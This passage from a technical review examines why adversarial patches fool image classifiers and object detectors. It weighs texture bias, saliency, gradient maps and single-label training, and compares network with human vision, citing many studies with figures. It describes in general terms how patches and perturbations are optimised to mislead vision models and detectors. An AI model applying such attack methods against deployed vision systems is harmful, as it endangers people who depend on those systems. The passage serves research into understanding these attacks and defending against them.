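Texture isn't necessary for a confident answer either. Wang, Yong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks*, optimised plain shapes on a black background until a network assigned them to a chosen class. They described each outline by a Fourier series, a sum of circular motions at different speeds:

z(t) = sum of c_k × e^(ikt), for k from −K to K

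As t runs from 0 to 2π, the point z(t) travels once around the outline. The numbers c_k set the size and starting angle of each motion. With K = 1 the outline is an ellipse, and a larger K allows finer details. Wang and colleagues optimised only these numbers, so they couldn't add any pattern inside the shape.

ResNet-50's confidence in "ice bear" rose from 1.14% with K = 5 to 98.86% with K = 25. The shape for "tench" also looked like a fish to people. The success rate across all 1,000 classes exceeded 96% for most of the seven networks when K was above 20, and reached about 90% for Swin.

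But optimised outlines differ from ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised plain silhouettes of real objects much less well than people did. Optimisation evidently finds details in an outline that affect a network unusually strongly, much as it makes a patch more effective than a photograph of a toaster. The optimised shapes also appeared without any other object, so they show that an outline can determine a classifier's output, but not that it can do so when the image also contains a banana.

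Wang and colleagues also used such shapes as windows onto photographs, shrinking each window as long as ResNet-50 still gave the right answer. The network recognised a racket from 3.95% of the picture and a candle from 1.68%. Covering the face of a boxer dog, 11.49% of the picture, changed the answer to "basenji", another breed. The visible regions contain both texture and shape, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the window's outline can also give the network evidence. Still, the results are consistent with a network that relies heavily on a few local details.

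### Do shape-biased networks resist patches?

If texture bias made networks vulnerable, reducing it should make patches less effective. Yang and colleagues tested this with the patches that they filled with textures of the target class. They had generated these textures from the statistics of VGG19's features, and a search program chose the texture, the piece of it to use and its position. Such patches should work poorly on a network that learned from stylised pictures, but the results were almost the same as for an ordinary ResNet-50:

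| | ResNet-50 | Network trained on stylised pictures |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy without patches | 72.8% | 73.7% |
| Accuracy with patches | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Area covered | 3.10% | 3.17% |
| Target class returned, in a separate test | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| Area covered in that test | 7.80% | 8.36% |

The search needed about 11% more attempts to produce the target class on the stylised network, so any added resistance was slight.

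However, the network in this test may not have had a strong shape bias. It was slightly more accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50, whereas the version that Geirhos and colleagues trained only on stylised pictures was 16 points less accurate. Its accuracy matches that of another of their versions, which was trained on both stylised and ordinary pictures and then further on ordinary ones. The further training may have restored much of the texture bias. Yang and colleagues did not report the network's shape bias, so their result is weaker evidence against the texture explanation than it first appears.

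In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021), Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues used networks whose shape bias is better documented. They trained two sizes of DeiT only on stylised pictures, which gave the larger one a shape bias of 93%. Universal patches that only had to cause some wrong answer were more effective against these networks than against those trained on ordinary pictures. The same was true of a convolutional network. Naseer and colleagues attribute this to a trade-off between shape bias and robustness.

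Lower accuracy could also be responsible. The larger DeiT classified only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly after stylised training, so its margins were probably thin. Naseer and colleagues also left out the usual variations of the training pictures for the stylised transformers, which may have weakened them further. Their experiment doesn't support the idea that shape bias protects against patches, but it doesn't establish that shape bias does harm.

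Adversarial training offers a third, indirect comparison. It trains a network to classify faintly perturbed pictures correctly, and *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* (2020) describes such networks as more shape-biased. Yang and colleagues tested one of these networks, a deeper ResNet with extra layers to suppress noise in its features. Textured patches lowered its accuracy from 61.6% to 1.3%. Plain coloured rectangles reduced it to zero while covering 0.48% of the picture, compared with 5.41% for ResNet-50. Yang and colleagues did not measure this network's shape bias, and the network differs from ResNet-50 in several other ways.

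A fair test would compare how patches affect networks with the same architecture and similar accuracy but different shape biases. Hermann and colleagues trained a suitable pair of ResNet-50s. The one trained on centre crops had a shape bias of 28.4% and an accuracy of 70.7%, and the one trained on the most heavily altered pictures had a shape bias of 62.2% and an accuracy of 71.1%. The researchers tested their networks on sketches and stylised pictures but not on patches, and no one seems to have published this comparison.

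## Does the network treat the patch as the most salient thing in the image?

Brown and colleagues favour an explanation based on how images are labelled, rather than on texture or shape. An ImageNet photograph may show a dog, a ball and a sofa, but only one label counts as correct, so training forces a network to learn which item is the most salient. On this view, a patch overrides the rest of the image because it is far more salient to the network than any real object.

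Brown and colleagues give this explanation in a few sentences and don't define "salient", but they do use it to make a prediction. They expect an object detector, which has to report every object in a picture, to report a toaster patch as a toaster and still find everything else.

The explanation combines two claims: that training with one label per image teaches networks to detect a dominant item, and that patches are dominant in this sense. Either claim could be true without the other.

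### Repairing a patched image

Karmon and colleagues tested the claim about patches by repairing patched images. In one example, a patch had made Inception-v3 classify a killer whale as a baseball. They calculated the gradient of the "killer whale" score, which gives how much a small change to each pixel would raise that score. They then changed all the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the score, and repeated this until the network returned "killer whale". They added up the sizes of the changes at each pixel to map the repair. If the patch were by far the most salient thing in the image, most of the repair should have been there.

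Much of the change was inside the patch, but many of the changes strengthened features of the whale's body. In another version, Karmon and colleagues lowered the "baseball" score without trying to raise the whale's. This required less change overall, and at least as much of it was outside the patch as inside. When a patch had made the network classify a sports car as an "iPod", both kinds of repair barely changed the patch. The repair towards "sports car" mostly changed the front of the car and its surroundings.

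They then repaired 2,800 images, made by placing each of their 28 universal patches in the bottom right corner of 100 photographs. In each map, they looked for the most active window of the same size as the patch, 42 by 42 pixels, and checked whether it overlapped the patch. They ranked the windows by their largest single value or by the sum of their values:

| Patch and type of repair | Overlap, by largest value | Overlap, by sum |
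|---|---:|---:|
| Unrestricted pixel values, towards the original class | 0.4% | 0.15% |
| Unrestricted pixel values, away from the target class | 0.5% | 0.13% |
| Valid pixel values, towards the original class | 0.6% | 5.4% |
| Valid pixel values, away from the target class | 0.7% | 5.2% |

Karmon and colleagues conclude that the patch is not particularly salient to the network, and that the network may fail to locate it.

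The paper doesn't give a baseline for these percentages. A window of this size has 258 by 258 possible positions in a 299 by 299 pixel image, and 42 by 42 of them overlap a patch in the corner, so a window chosen at random would overlap the patch about 2.7% of the time. Six of the eight results are well below this rate, and the two highest are about twice it. Karmon and colleagues had also chosen the corner to avoid the main object, which made it an unfavourable place to find the most active window. Maps for the same photographs without patches would show how often the most active window lies in that corner anyway.

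A patch may even have a small gradient because it is effective. The optimisation keeps changing the patch's pixels while small changes help, so it tends to end where they no longer help much. This is only a tendency here, since Karmon and colleagues stopped optimising once the target class had reached 90% probability in 30 consecutive steps, and the repairs followed a slightly different score from the optimisation. Still, this tendency is a reason not to take a small gradient as a sign of a small effect.

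### How much of the gradient lies in the patch

Gu and colleagues measured the gradient without repairing the image. They calculated it once for each patched image, ignored the signs, and added up the three colour values at each pixel. The share of the total that lay inside the patch was:

| Network and patch width | Patch's share of the area | Gradient share, true class | Gradient share, wrong class |
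|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50, 16 pixels | 0.51% | 0.42% | 0.55% |
| DeiT-small, 16 pixels | 0.51% | 1.98% | 2.21% |
| ResNet-50, 32 pixels | 2.04% | 1.40% | 2.08% |
| DeiT-small, 32 pixels | 2.04% | 5.33% | 6.31% |

On ResNet-50, the patch had about as much gradient as expected from its area alone, or slightly less. On DeiT-small, the transformer, it had 2.6 to 4.3 times as much. The largest value in the map for the wrong class fell inside the 16-pixel patch in 9.63% of cases on DeiT-small and 0.25% on ResNet-50, compared with about 0.5% expected by chance.

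Gu and colleagues take this as further evidence that patches draw a transformer's attention. The difference between the two networks is clear, but even on DeiT-small about 98% of the gradient lay outside the 16-pixel patch. In the paper's examples, the object is still the brightest part of DeiT's map. The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because the averages cover all patches. If that includes unsuccessful ones, they would lower ResNet-50's figures more, since single-square patches failed much more often on it than on DeiT-small.

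In the ResNet-50 results, the gradient of a successful patch looks like that of any other part of the image. This is odd if the gradient measures importance, since the patch must have caused the new answer because nothing else in the image changed.

### Sensitivity, contribution and removal

A gradient map shows the score's sensitivity to each pixel, meaning how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. It doesn't measure how much a region contributes to the score, or how much the score would change if the region were removed.

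Suppose that an image has two regions with evidence for "toaster". The strength of this evidence is a in region A and b in region B, and the network calculates

toaster logit = min(a, 10) + b

The first term saturates once a reaches 10, so more evidence in region A has no further effect. If a is 14 and b is 2, the toaster logit is 12. Suppose the banana logit is 9 regardless of what happens to the two regions. The network then returns "toaster" because 12 is greater than 9.

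| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Change in the toaster logit per unit of extra evidence | 0 | 1 |
| Contribution to the toaster logit | 10 | 2 |
| Toaster logit without the region | 2 | 10 |
| Answer without the region | Banana | Toaster |

Suppose a gradient map is dark at the patch and bright at another region. If removing the patch changes the answer from "toaster" to "banana", but removing the bright region leaves it at "toaster", the map highlights the wrong region.

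Removing a region can also mislead. If the toaster logit were instead min(a + b, 10), with a at 14 and b at 12, removing either region would leave it at 10. Each region would seem irrelevant, although the two together supply the entire logit. A removed region also has to be filled with something else, and even a grey square can disturb a network, as the spider's web in Karjauv's photograph showed.

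In ResNet-50, sensitivity differs from contribution even without saturation. The logit for a class is the average of 49 local logits, so its gradient with respect to the features in each cell of the last feature map is the same, the class's weight vector divided by 49. In the earlier example, this gradient therefore doesn't show which four patched cells decided the answer. The gradient with respect to the pixels does vary across the image, because it also depends on the earlier layers, but it reflects how quickly the features change with each pixel rather than how large they already are.

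The experiments by Karmon and colleagues and Gu and colleagues therefore show that a convolutional network's score can be rather insensitive to small changes in the patch, but not that the patch contributes little. Karmon and colleagues go too far when they infer from the gradients that the classifier attributes the target class to other parts of the image and not to the patch. Their repairs show which small changes would most efficiently restore the original class. Strengthening the whale can be the easiest way to do that even if the patch caused the error.

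### Methods that do find the patch

Grad-CAM, the method that Kazoom and colleagues used to choose positions for their patches, combines the gradient with the size of the features. For a given class, it first calculates a weight α for each of the numbers in a local feature, by averaging the derivative of the class's logit with respect to that number over all positions. The value of the map at a position with the local feature h is then

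max(0, α₁h₁ + α₂h₂ + … + α_n h_n)

where n is 2,048 for ResNet-50. In that network, each α is simply the class's own weight for that number, divided by 49. The sum is therefore the local logit without its constant, divided by 49, and Grad-CAM sets it to zero where it is negative. So on ResNet-50, the map shows each cell's positive contribution to the logit, and a patch that works through a few very large local logits should stand out.

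Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash measured how clearly ordinary patches stand out in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification*. They used a version of VGG19 and placed a 64-by-64-pixel patch in the top left corner of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, covering 8.2% of the area. They fitted each patch to its picture to make the network predict a randomly chosen class, which worked in 99.98% of cases. On average, 76.26% of the total value of the Grad-CAM map lay inside the patch, about nine times its share of the area. Because VGG19 ends in several fully connected layers, the map doesn't show exact contributions as it would for ResNet-50, but it usually highlighted the right place.

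When the patch only had to produce any wrong answer, its share of the map was 50.87%. This may be because such a patch can promote a class that already has support elsewhere in the picture, so that part of the evidence for the wrong answer lies outside the patch. Subramanya and colleagues also show that a patch's visibility in an explanation need not match its effect on the answer.

These results aren't directly comparable with Gu and colleagues' figures, because the networks differ and this patch is between four and 16 times as large. Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2019) compared methods more directly in *Recovering Localized Adversarial Attacks*, applying several explanation methods to the same attacked images and the same network, Inception-v3, which Karmon and colleagues had also used. They started with 112 of their own photographs, divided each into regions by colour, and altered one region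 at a time until the network returned "wolf spider". This gave 608 images in which they knew exactly which region caused the error.

They compared plain gradients, guided backpropagation and LIME. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but discards negative values as they pass back through the layers. LIME works without gradients. It divides the image into small groups of neighbouring pixels, varies these groups in many copies of the image, and fits a simple linear model to the network's answers. The model's weights estimate how much each group supports the answer.

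Each method then marked the same number of pixels as most influential. Göpfert and colleagues scored the result by the Jaccard index, which is the area shared by the marked pixels and the attacked region divided by the total area they cover. If both contain 1,000 pixels and share 500, the index is 500 / 1,500, or 0.33. LIME had an average rank of 1.36 among the three methods, guided backpropagation 2.06 and plain gradients 2.58. All three did clearly better than random selection.

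The order fits the distinction between sensitivity and contribution, because plain gradients came last and the method that makes larger changes to the image came first. But the ranks don't show how well any method did. The better-than-chance result for plain gradients also seems to conflict with most of the results from the corner patches, though differences between the attacks could explain this. Göpfert and colleagues added perturbations that looked like faint noise to relatively small regions, some of which contained a whole object, while Karmon and colleagues replaced the pixels in a corner away from the main object. A faint change that leaves the object in place may also leave more of the object's gradient intact.

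A saliency map can also change depending on which class it is computed for. Kotyan and Vargas (2021), in *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images*, changed only a few pixels in small CIFAR-10 pictures and compared saliency maps before and after. The map for the wrong class shifted to the altered pixels, while the map for the true class hardly changed. The Grad-CAM maps were less consistent and sometimes moved away from those pixels. Kotyan and Vargas base these conclusions on a handful of example pictures and did not measure the shift. In Gu and colleagues' figures, the patch's gradient share was also higher for the wrong class than for the true class on both networks and at both sizes, but the difference was small. Karmon and colleagues rarely found the patch even when they followed the gradient of the target class.

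If "salient" means "contributing most to the answer", the second half of the hypothesis holds up fairly well for patches with a chosen target. But it also becomes less informative, because it just restates that the patch supplies more evidence for that answer than anything else in the image.

### One label, several objects

The claim about training is harder to test on ImageNet because nobody controls which of several objects gave a photograph its label. Karjauv generated pictures in which the labelled object is known. Each picture contains three to five geometric symbols on a light background. The symbols come from 20 classes and have random positions, sizes, rotations and colours. Each picture's only label is the class of one of its symbols, chosen at random. Karjauv trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer from scratch on 500,000 of these pictures.

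No network can predict a random choice. The best it can do is to name one of the visible symbols and hope that it is the right one, which succeeds in a third, a quarter or a fifth of cases, depending on the number of symbols. The average is

(1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 3 = 26.1%

Both networks reached about 26%. Yet when Karjauv applied the final layer to the individual cells, ResNet-18 named a symbol that was really there in 94% of the cells that contained one. The transformer did so in 63%. (Its figure fell to 35.5% when training continued, and Karjauv warns against reading the gap as a difference between architectures, because the training settings were not tuned for transformers.)

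A network can therefore learn to recognise every object at its location even when each training picture has only one label. The ResNet-18 could learn the symbols that were unlabelled in one picture because they were labelled in others. Its image-level accuracy of 26% reflects almost none of what it had learned.

Karjauv also used photographs from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have outlined the objects. About 60% of the training photographs contained more than one class, and Karjauv again labeled each of these with one of its classes, chosen at random. Karjauv trained only the final layer, using features that DINOv2 had already learned in another way. This layer classified 47.7% of the photographs correctly, but gave the right class for at least one cell on the object in 93.5% of them.

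Some evidence suggests that ordinary ImageNet training doesn't teach a network to ignore everything except the main item in an image. On a set of labels that lists every class present in each image, the classes that ResNet-50 predicted somewhere on its map included 92.0% of the labels. This figure probably overstates how well the network detects secondary items, because it makes 49 predictions per image and many images have only one label.

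Networks may still learn salience when the training labels reflect it. In the synthetic pictures, the label was chosen at random, so preferring large or central symbols would not have reduced a network's training error. The label of a real photograph is more likely to name the thing the photographer pointed the camera at. Suppose that photographs with a dog and a ball are labelled "dog" four times out of five and "ball" otherwise. A network minimises its training error on them by giving "dog" 80% and "ball" 20%, which requires a dog logit about 1.4 higher than the ball logit. It can do this by producing somewhat larger local logits for dogs than for balls.

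Learned salience would then be only a difference in the size of local logits, which also decides the outcome when a patch is present. The hypothesis of Brown and colleagues is therefore compatible with the account based on averaging. But preferences learned from such photographs amount to a point or two, while the toaster sticker shifted the difference between two logits by at least 8. The labels may explain why the network favours one object over another, but not why an optimised pattern can affect the output more than a real toaster does.

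Single labels create competition at the output, because the softmax lets a high toaster logit lower the probability of a banana whose own logit hasn't changed. If the network gave each class a separate yes-or-no probability, a banana logit of 12 would keep the banana's probability above 99.9%, and the network would output both labels. A patch could then hide the banana only by lowering the banana logit itself.

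### Do the other objects survive in a detector?

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and gives each box a label and a confidence score. People have marked every object of the listed classes in its training images, so it isn't trained to choose just one.

An example picture in *DPATCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) seems to confirm the prediction. It shows a scene with the original toaster patch pasted in, and the detector Faster R-CNN still labels all the real objects correctly. However, Brown and colleagues optimised that patch against classifiers, and patches often lose most of their effect on networks they weren't optimised for. The detectors in the paper's main experiments can also output only 20 classes, and toaster isn't one of them. If the example comes from the same detector, it couldn't have labelled the patch a toaster anyway.

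Liu and colleagues then optimised patches against the detectors themselves. They measured the effect by mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a detector finds the right objects with well-placed boxes and makes few false detections. A perfect detector scores 100%. Faster R-CNN scored 75.10% without a patch, 2.90% with a patch meant only to disrupt it, and 0.98% with a 20-by-20-pixel patch whose target class was "tv".

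False boxes on the patch can't explain this. The score is an average of separate scores for each class, so a patch that the detector labels a television can lower the score for televisions but not for boats. Yet the scores for boats and bicycles fell to zero. The patch was in the top left corner and too small to cover many objects, so the detector must have missed objects that were in plain view.

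Liu and colleagues also recorded where the detectors searched for objects. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them. These regions were spread over the whole image until a patch was added, when they clustered around it. The same happened in YOLO, a single-stage detector. This is perhaps the closest thing to the salience Brown and colleagues had in mind, and it appeared in networks trained to detect every object in an image.

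A strong patch doesn't automatically make the detector miss the other objects, though. With the target class "cow", mAP fell to 0.38%, but with "bike" it fell only to 24.72% and with "boat" to 33.50%. The optimisation also encouraged the detector to miss the other objects, because it treated the patch as the only correct detection in the picture. Brown and colleagues optimised their patches only to raise the probability of "toaster".

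Lovisotto and colleagues provide a cleaner measurement of the effect at a distance. They tested DETR, a detector that passes the features of a ResNet through a transformer. Their patch was near the top left corner, covered less than 0.64% of the picture, and had the aim of making the detector miss objects. In scoring the results, they ignored every box that lay mostly on the patch, and did the same with the real objects there. The table shows mAP on 100 MS-COCO pictures:

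| ResNet inside DETR | Without patch | Patch optimised for missed objects | Patch also optimised for attention |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet-50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 21.03 |
| ResNet-50, finer feature map | 54.25 | 17.67 | 7.34 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.07 |
| ResNet-101, finer feature map | 56.74 | 34.71 | 4.19 |

In the worst case, the detector missed the vast majority of objects elsewhere in the picture. Attention evidently helps to spread the damage in DETR, since patches optimised to attract attention did much more harm. But patches optimised only to make the detector miss objects also lowered mAP by 18 to 37 points.

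These results contradict the idea that a patch affects only its own part of a scene. They don't quite refute Brown and colleagues' prediction as worded, because it was about a patch whose only purpose is to look like a toaster. To test that, someone would have to optimise such a patch against a detector, with no reward for hiding other objects, and count how many of the other objects the detector still finds.

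The results weaken the claim about training. If a small patch can suppress objects across the picture in a network trained on fully labelled scenes, then training with one label per image isn't necessary for one region to override the rest. But the ResNet inside a detector is commonly trained first as an ImageNet classifier, so that earlier single-label training may still affect it.

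## Do people and networks rely on different parts of an image?

A person looking at the tabletop photograph would presumably report a banana, a notebook and an odd sticker. People and networks may rely on different regions of an image, or they may respond to much the same patterns, with people not letting the sticker decide the answer. Some experiments compare maps of the regions that people and networks use, and others show people patterns that researchers optimised to mislead networks.

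### Maps of what people use

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, took their human importance maps from two online games, ClickMe and Clicktionary. In both, a player marks the regions of a picture that seem most useful for recognising the object in it. The game copies these regions onto a blank canvas, where a partner tries to name the object as quickly as possible. The partner is another person in Clicktionary and the network VGG16 in ClickMe. A pixel's importance is the probability that a player clicked on it. ClickMe covers 196,499 ImageNet pictures and Clicktionary only 200, but the Clicktionary maps are more reliable.

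Players marked little of the background. On animals they mostly chose parts of the face, and on other objects the parts that make the object usable, such as the blade of a shovel.

For the networks, Fel and colleagues used gradient maps. They ranked the pixels of each picture by importance, once for people and once for the network, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. People don't agree perfectly either. When Fel and colleagues split the players into two random halves, the maps of the two halves had an average correlation of 0.66. They used this as the standard:

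alignment = (average correlation between network and human maps) / 0.66

The best of 84 networks, DenseNet-121, had an alignment of 38%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. As a baseline, Fel and colleagues averaged all the ClickMe maps into one map, brightest near the centre, and used it as the prediction for every picture. Only half of the networks did better than this map, even though it contains no information about the individual picture.

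### More accurate networks, less human maps

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet-121, alignment fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt classified 85.8% of the ImageNet pictures correctly, the most of any network in the comparison, but its alignment was 22%. The BagNet with 33-pixel tiles had the same alignment but an accuracy of only 63%.

The Clicktionary maps gave a similar result. This check matters because ClickMe players are helping a network, VGG16, and may learn to mark what it recognises instead of what they would use themselves.

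Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* that the decline in alignment has continued in newer networks. They tested hundreds of networks. On a version of ImageNet that lists every object in a picture, 111 matched human accuracy and four exceeded it. A ResNet with adversarial training matched the ClickMe maps most closely, accounting for about half of the variation in them. Alignment dropped steeply among networks more accurate than this one. In the paper's examples, an ordinary vision transformer responded to backgrounds and watermarks that people had not marked.

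Researchers still use ClickMe as a benchmark, and *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the comparison between people and networks to models that combine images and text.

These results are not strong evidence that people and networks rely on different regions, because a gradient map doesn't show what a network relies on. It shows only sensitivity to small changes, whereas the players chose regions that would let a partner recognise the object. The map also depends on how the network is built. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) compares ClickMe maps with a classifier that works on a compressed version of each image, and avoids plain gradients because the compression step could dominate them.

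Results are less consistent when studies compare the answers of people and networks instead of their maps. Linsley and colleagues themselves note that as networks have become more accurate, their decisions, and even their patterns of errors, have become more like those of people. Burgert and colleagues showed people and networks the same disrupted pictures and also found that several newer networks were closer to people than an older ResNet50 was.

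Recordings from monkeys suggest that accurate networks process images differently from primates, and this evidence doesn't depend on gradient maps. Linsley and colleagues describe tests of how well a network's internal activity predicts the responses of neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a brain area involved in recognising objects. The predictions improved as networks became more accurate, up to about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, and then became worse. These tests don't show which parts of an image the networks use.

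### Training a network on human maps

Fel and colleagues also tried to make networks use the same regions as people. Their method, the neural harmoniser, changes what the training program minimises:

total loss = classification error + λ₁ × (difference between network map and human map) + λ₂ × (sum of squared weights)

The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the added terms. The last term is a standard penalty on large weights. For the map term, the program puts both maps on the same scale, sets below-average values to zero, and compares them at several resolutions. A network therefore gets a lower loss if its gradient is high on a fox's face, where the players clicked, and low on the grass. The program omits the map term for pictures without a human map.

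This training raised a vision transformer's alignment from 28.7% to 72.6% and its accuracy by 4%. Accuracy also rose for VGG16 and ResNet50, and slightly for EfficientNet, so accuracy and human-like maps do not seem to conflict in general.

The rise in alignment is unsurprising, since the training directly rewarded it. A more independent test measured how much of an object people and networks needed to see. Fel and colleagues covered 200 pictures with noise, leaving visible between 1% and 100% of the pixels that Clicktionary players had found important. The 199 participants had 550 milliseconds to view each picture and decide whether it contained an animal. The harmonised transformer needed about as much of the object as people did, and matched them more closely than the ordinary transformer, although nobody had trained it on this task.

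Among networks without harmonised training, the BagNet with 33-pixel tiles matched people most closely in this test. This shows that at a quick glance, people's answers can resemble those of a network that only adds up local evidence. It doesn't mean that people recognise objects as a BagNet does, because a few visible fragments leave little overall shape for anyone to use.

Harmonised training also changes where adversarial perturbations fall. In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) used 1,000 pictures to search for the smallest perturbations that would change the answers of 283 networks. They correlated the perturbations to each picture with its ClickMe map. For MixNet-L, which was 79.0% accurate, the correlation was 0.38. For a large transformer that was 89.6% accurate, it was −0.15, so the perturbations fell slightly more on regions that people considered unimportant.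 On harmonised networks, they concentrated on features such as a monkey's face.

The more accurate networks also took larger perturbations to fool. Linsley and colleagues hope that if a perturbation has to alter a face, people will notice it more easily or be misled by it too. However, these perturbations are computed from gradients, which the harmoniser trains, so their location is partly another measurement of the same thing. They could also fall anywhere in the image, whereas a patch has to work from one region. Harmonised training doesn't limit the local logits that an unusual pattern in a corner can produce.

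### Changing only the object or only the background

Perturbing one part of a picture and observing the network's answer tests more directly how much the network relies on that part. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, calculated a faint perturbation for the whole picture, then applied only the part inside a rectangle around the object or only the part outside it. On AlexNet, the object part reduced accuracy almost as much as the whole perturbation. Accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher with only the background part.

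In *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with exact outlines of the objects instead of rectangles. They changed every affected colour value by the same amount, 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four networks classified an average of 81.8% of the clean pictures correctly. Changing only the object lowered this to 32.2–37.0%, depending on the method, while changing only the background lowered it to 60.6–69.0%.

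So these networks relied mainly on the object, as people do, though the background also affected their answers. This result need not conflict with Linsley and colleagues' finding that perturbations on ordinary networks alter the surroundings at least as much as the object, because they measured where the changes were largest, not which changes had the most effect. Even a network that relies mostly on the object can have a gradient map that only weakly resembles human clicks.

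The network can rely on the banana in ordinary photographs and still base its classification on a patch with a strong pattern when one is placed beside the banana.

### When a small crop ends recognition

People also depend on small details when they have little else to go by. Ullman and colleagues studied this in 2016 with pictures so small that cropping them slightly more made the object unrecognisable. Linsley, Feng and Serre describe the human response as all-or-nothing, in that losing a few pixels could end recognition. AlexNet and VGG did not show the same tendency. The study used very few pictures and networks that are now old, so it is unclear how general the difference is.

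One possible reason for the sudden failure is that people need the details to fit together. Suppose a small picture shows six details of a horse's head, and a crop removes one. A network that adds up local evidence loses about a sixth of it. A person may need the missing detail to make sense of the other five, and see only meaningless shapes without it. If so, people could also be less likely to count a few toaster-like details on a sticker as evidence for a toaster. Ullman and colleagues' experiment supports this idea only indirectly, because it removed details, whereas a patch adds them.

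### What people recognise in a perturbation

A perturbation made for one network usually looks like noise to people. Menn and colleagues suspected that it contains recognisable features, which are hard to see because noise obscures them and each network uses only some of them. For each of 200 pictures, they therefore averaged 2,700 perturbations, one for each of 270 networks on each of ten slightly noisy copies of the picture. Averaging 270 patterns shrinks their random parts to about a sixteenth of their size (1/√270) if those parts are independent, but preserves whatever the patterns have in common.

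Shapes such as a shark or a frog became visible in the averaged perturbations. Participants had to match each perturbation to one of 20 classes without seeing the original picture. They chose the original picture's class in 80.7% of cases, compared with 5% for guessing. The averaged perturbations also reduced the accuracy of four networks from 81.8% to 13.2%, while perturbations made for a single network reduced it only to 63.3%.

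The people in this test recognised the object that the perturbation was meant to hide, not the class that the network mistook it for. The perturbations were designed to cause any error, and they worked partly by adding a faint negative of the frog to its picture, which weakened the frog's features. People can identify this negative, so different networks must use some of the same visible features as people. This result doesn't show that the perturbation would make anyone mistake the frog for something else.

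Menn and colleagues find that perturbations with a target class more often add features of that class, which is closer to what a patch does. Patterns designed to work on several networks or from several viewpoints also tend to look more meaningful to people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) cite Brown and colleagues' toaster patch as an example and take the trend as a hint that such patterns could affect people too.

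### Pictures shown for a fifteenth of a second

Elsayed and colleagues tested this with 38 people. They optimised perturbations against ten convolutional networks at once, each with an added step that imitates the eye by blurring the outer parts of the picture. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 steps out of 255, which is visible but doesn't stop a person with enough time from recognising the object.

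Participants looked at the centre of a screen, where a picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a series of random black-and-white patterns. They then chose between two classes: cat or dog, spider or snake, broccoli or cabbage. Some pictures were clean, and others had a perturbation towards the wrong class. As a control, Elsayed and colleagues turned some perturbations upside down before adding them, so that they kept their strength and general appearance but no longer matched the picture.

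Most participants made more errors with the perturbation than with either control:

| Pair of classes | Less accurate than on clean pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down perturbation |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cat or dog | 29 of 35 people | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 19 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 21 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

In another version of the experiment, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people saw an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target class, the one the perturbation was aimed at, significantly more often than chance for all three pairs of classes. Poor image quality alone can't explain this, because it wouldn't favour one wrong answer over the other.

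The perturbations affected networks much more than people. They succeeded in 57% to 89% of cases on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used to make them. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, put the loss of human accuracy at less than 10%.

The effect usually disappeared when people had more time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that longer viewing allows feedback from later to earlier stages of the brain's visual system, and the networks in their experiment lack such feedback. They leave open whether feedback makes people more robust in general, or whether patterns made for networks without feedback don't work on brains that have it.

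The same researchers and several others later studied less visible changes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that these influence people's choices too. This effect is weaker than a confident wrong answer, however. A perturbation can make an elephant seem slightly more clock-like to someone who would never call it a clock.

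### Guessing the machine's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) gave people as much time as they wanted and usually asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen for a picture. They told participants that the machine had given surprising answers to some pictures. Most of the eight experiments used "fooling images", abstract patterns that a network confidently classifies as an object. One is a golden blob that AlexNet classifies as a bagel.

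Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of participants who agreed with the machine more often than chance. Dujmović and colleagues recalculated the results as average agreement, which gives a different impression:

| Pictures | Options | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement by chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
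| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, all labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

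Both columns are correct, but the first is easy to misread. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, someone who guesses blindly will match the machine once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that 37.2% of people guessing blindly would get exactly one match, and about 26% would get more. So about 45% of them (26 + 37.2 / 2) would be counted as agreeing with the machine. None of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments agreed with it on at least half of the pictures.

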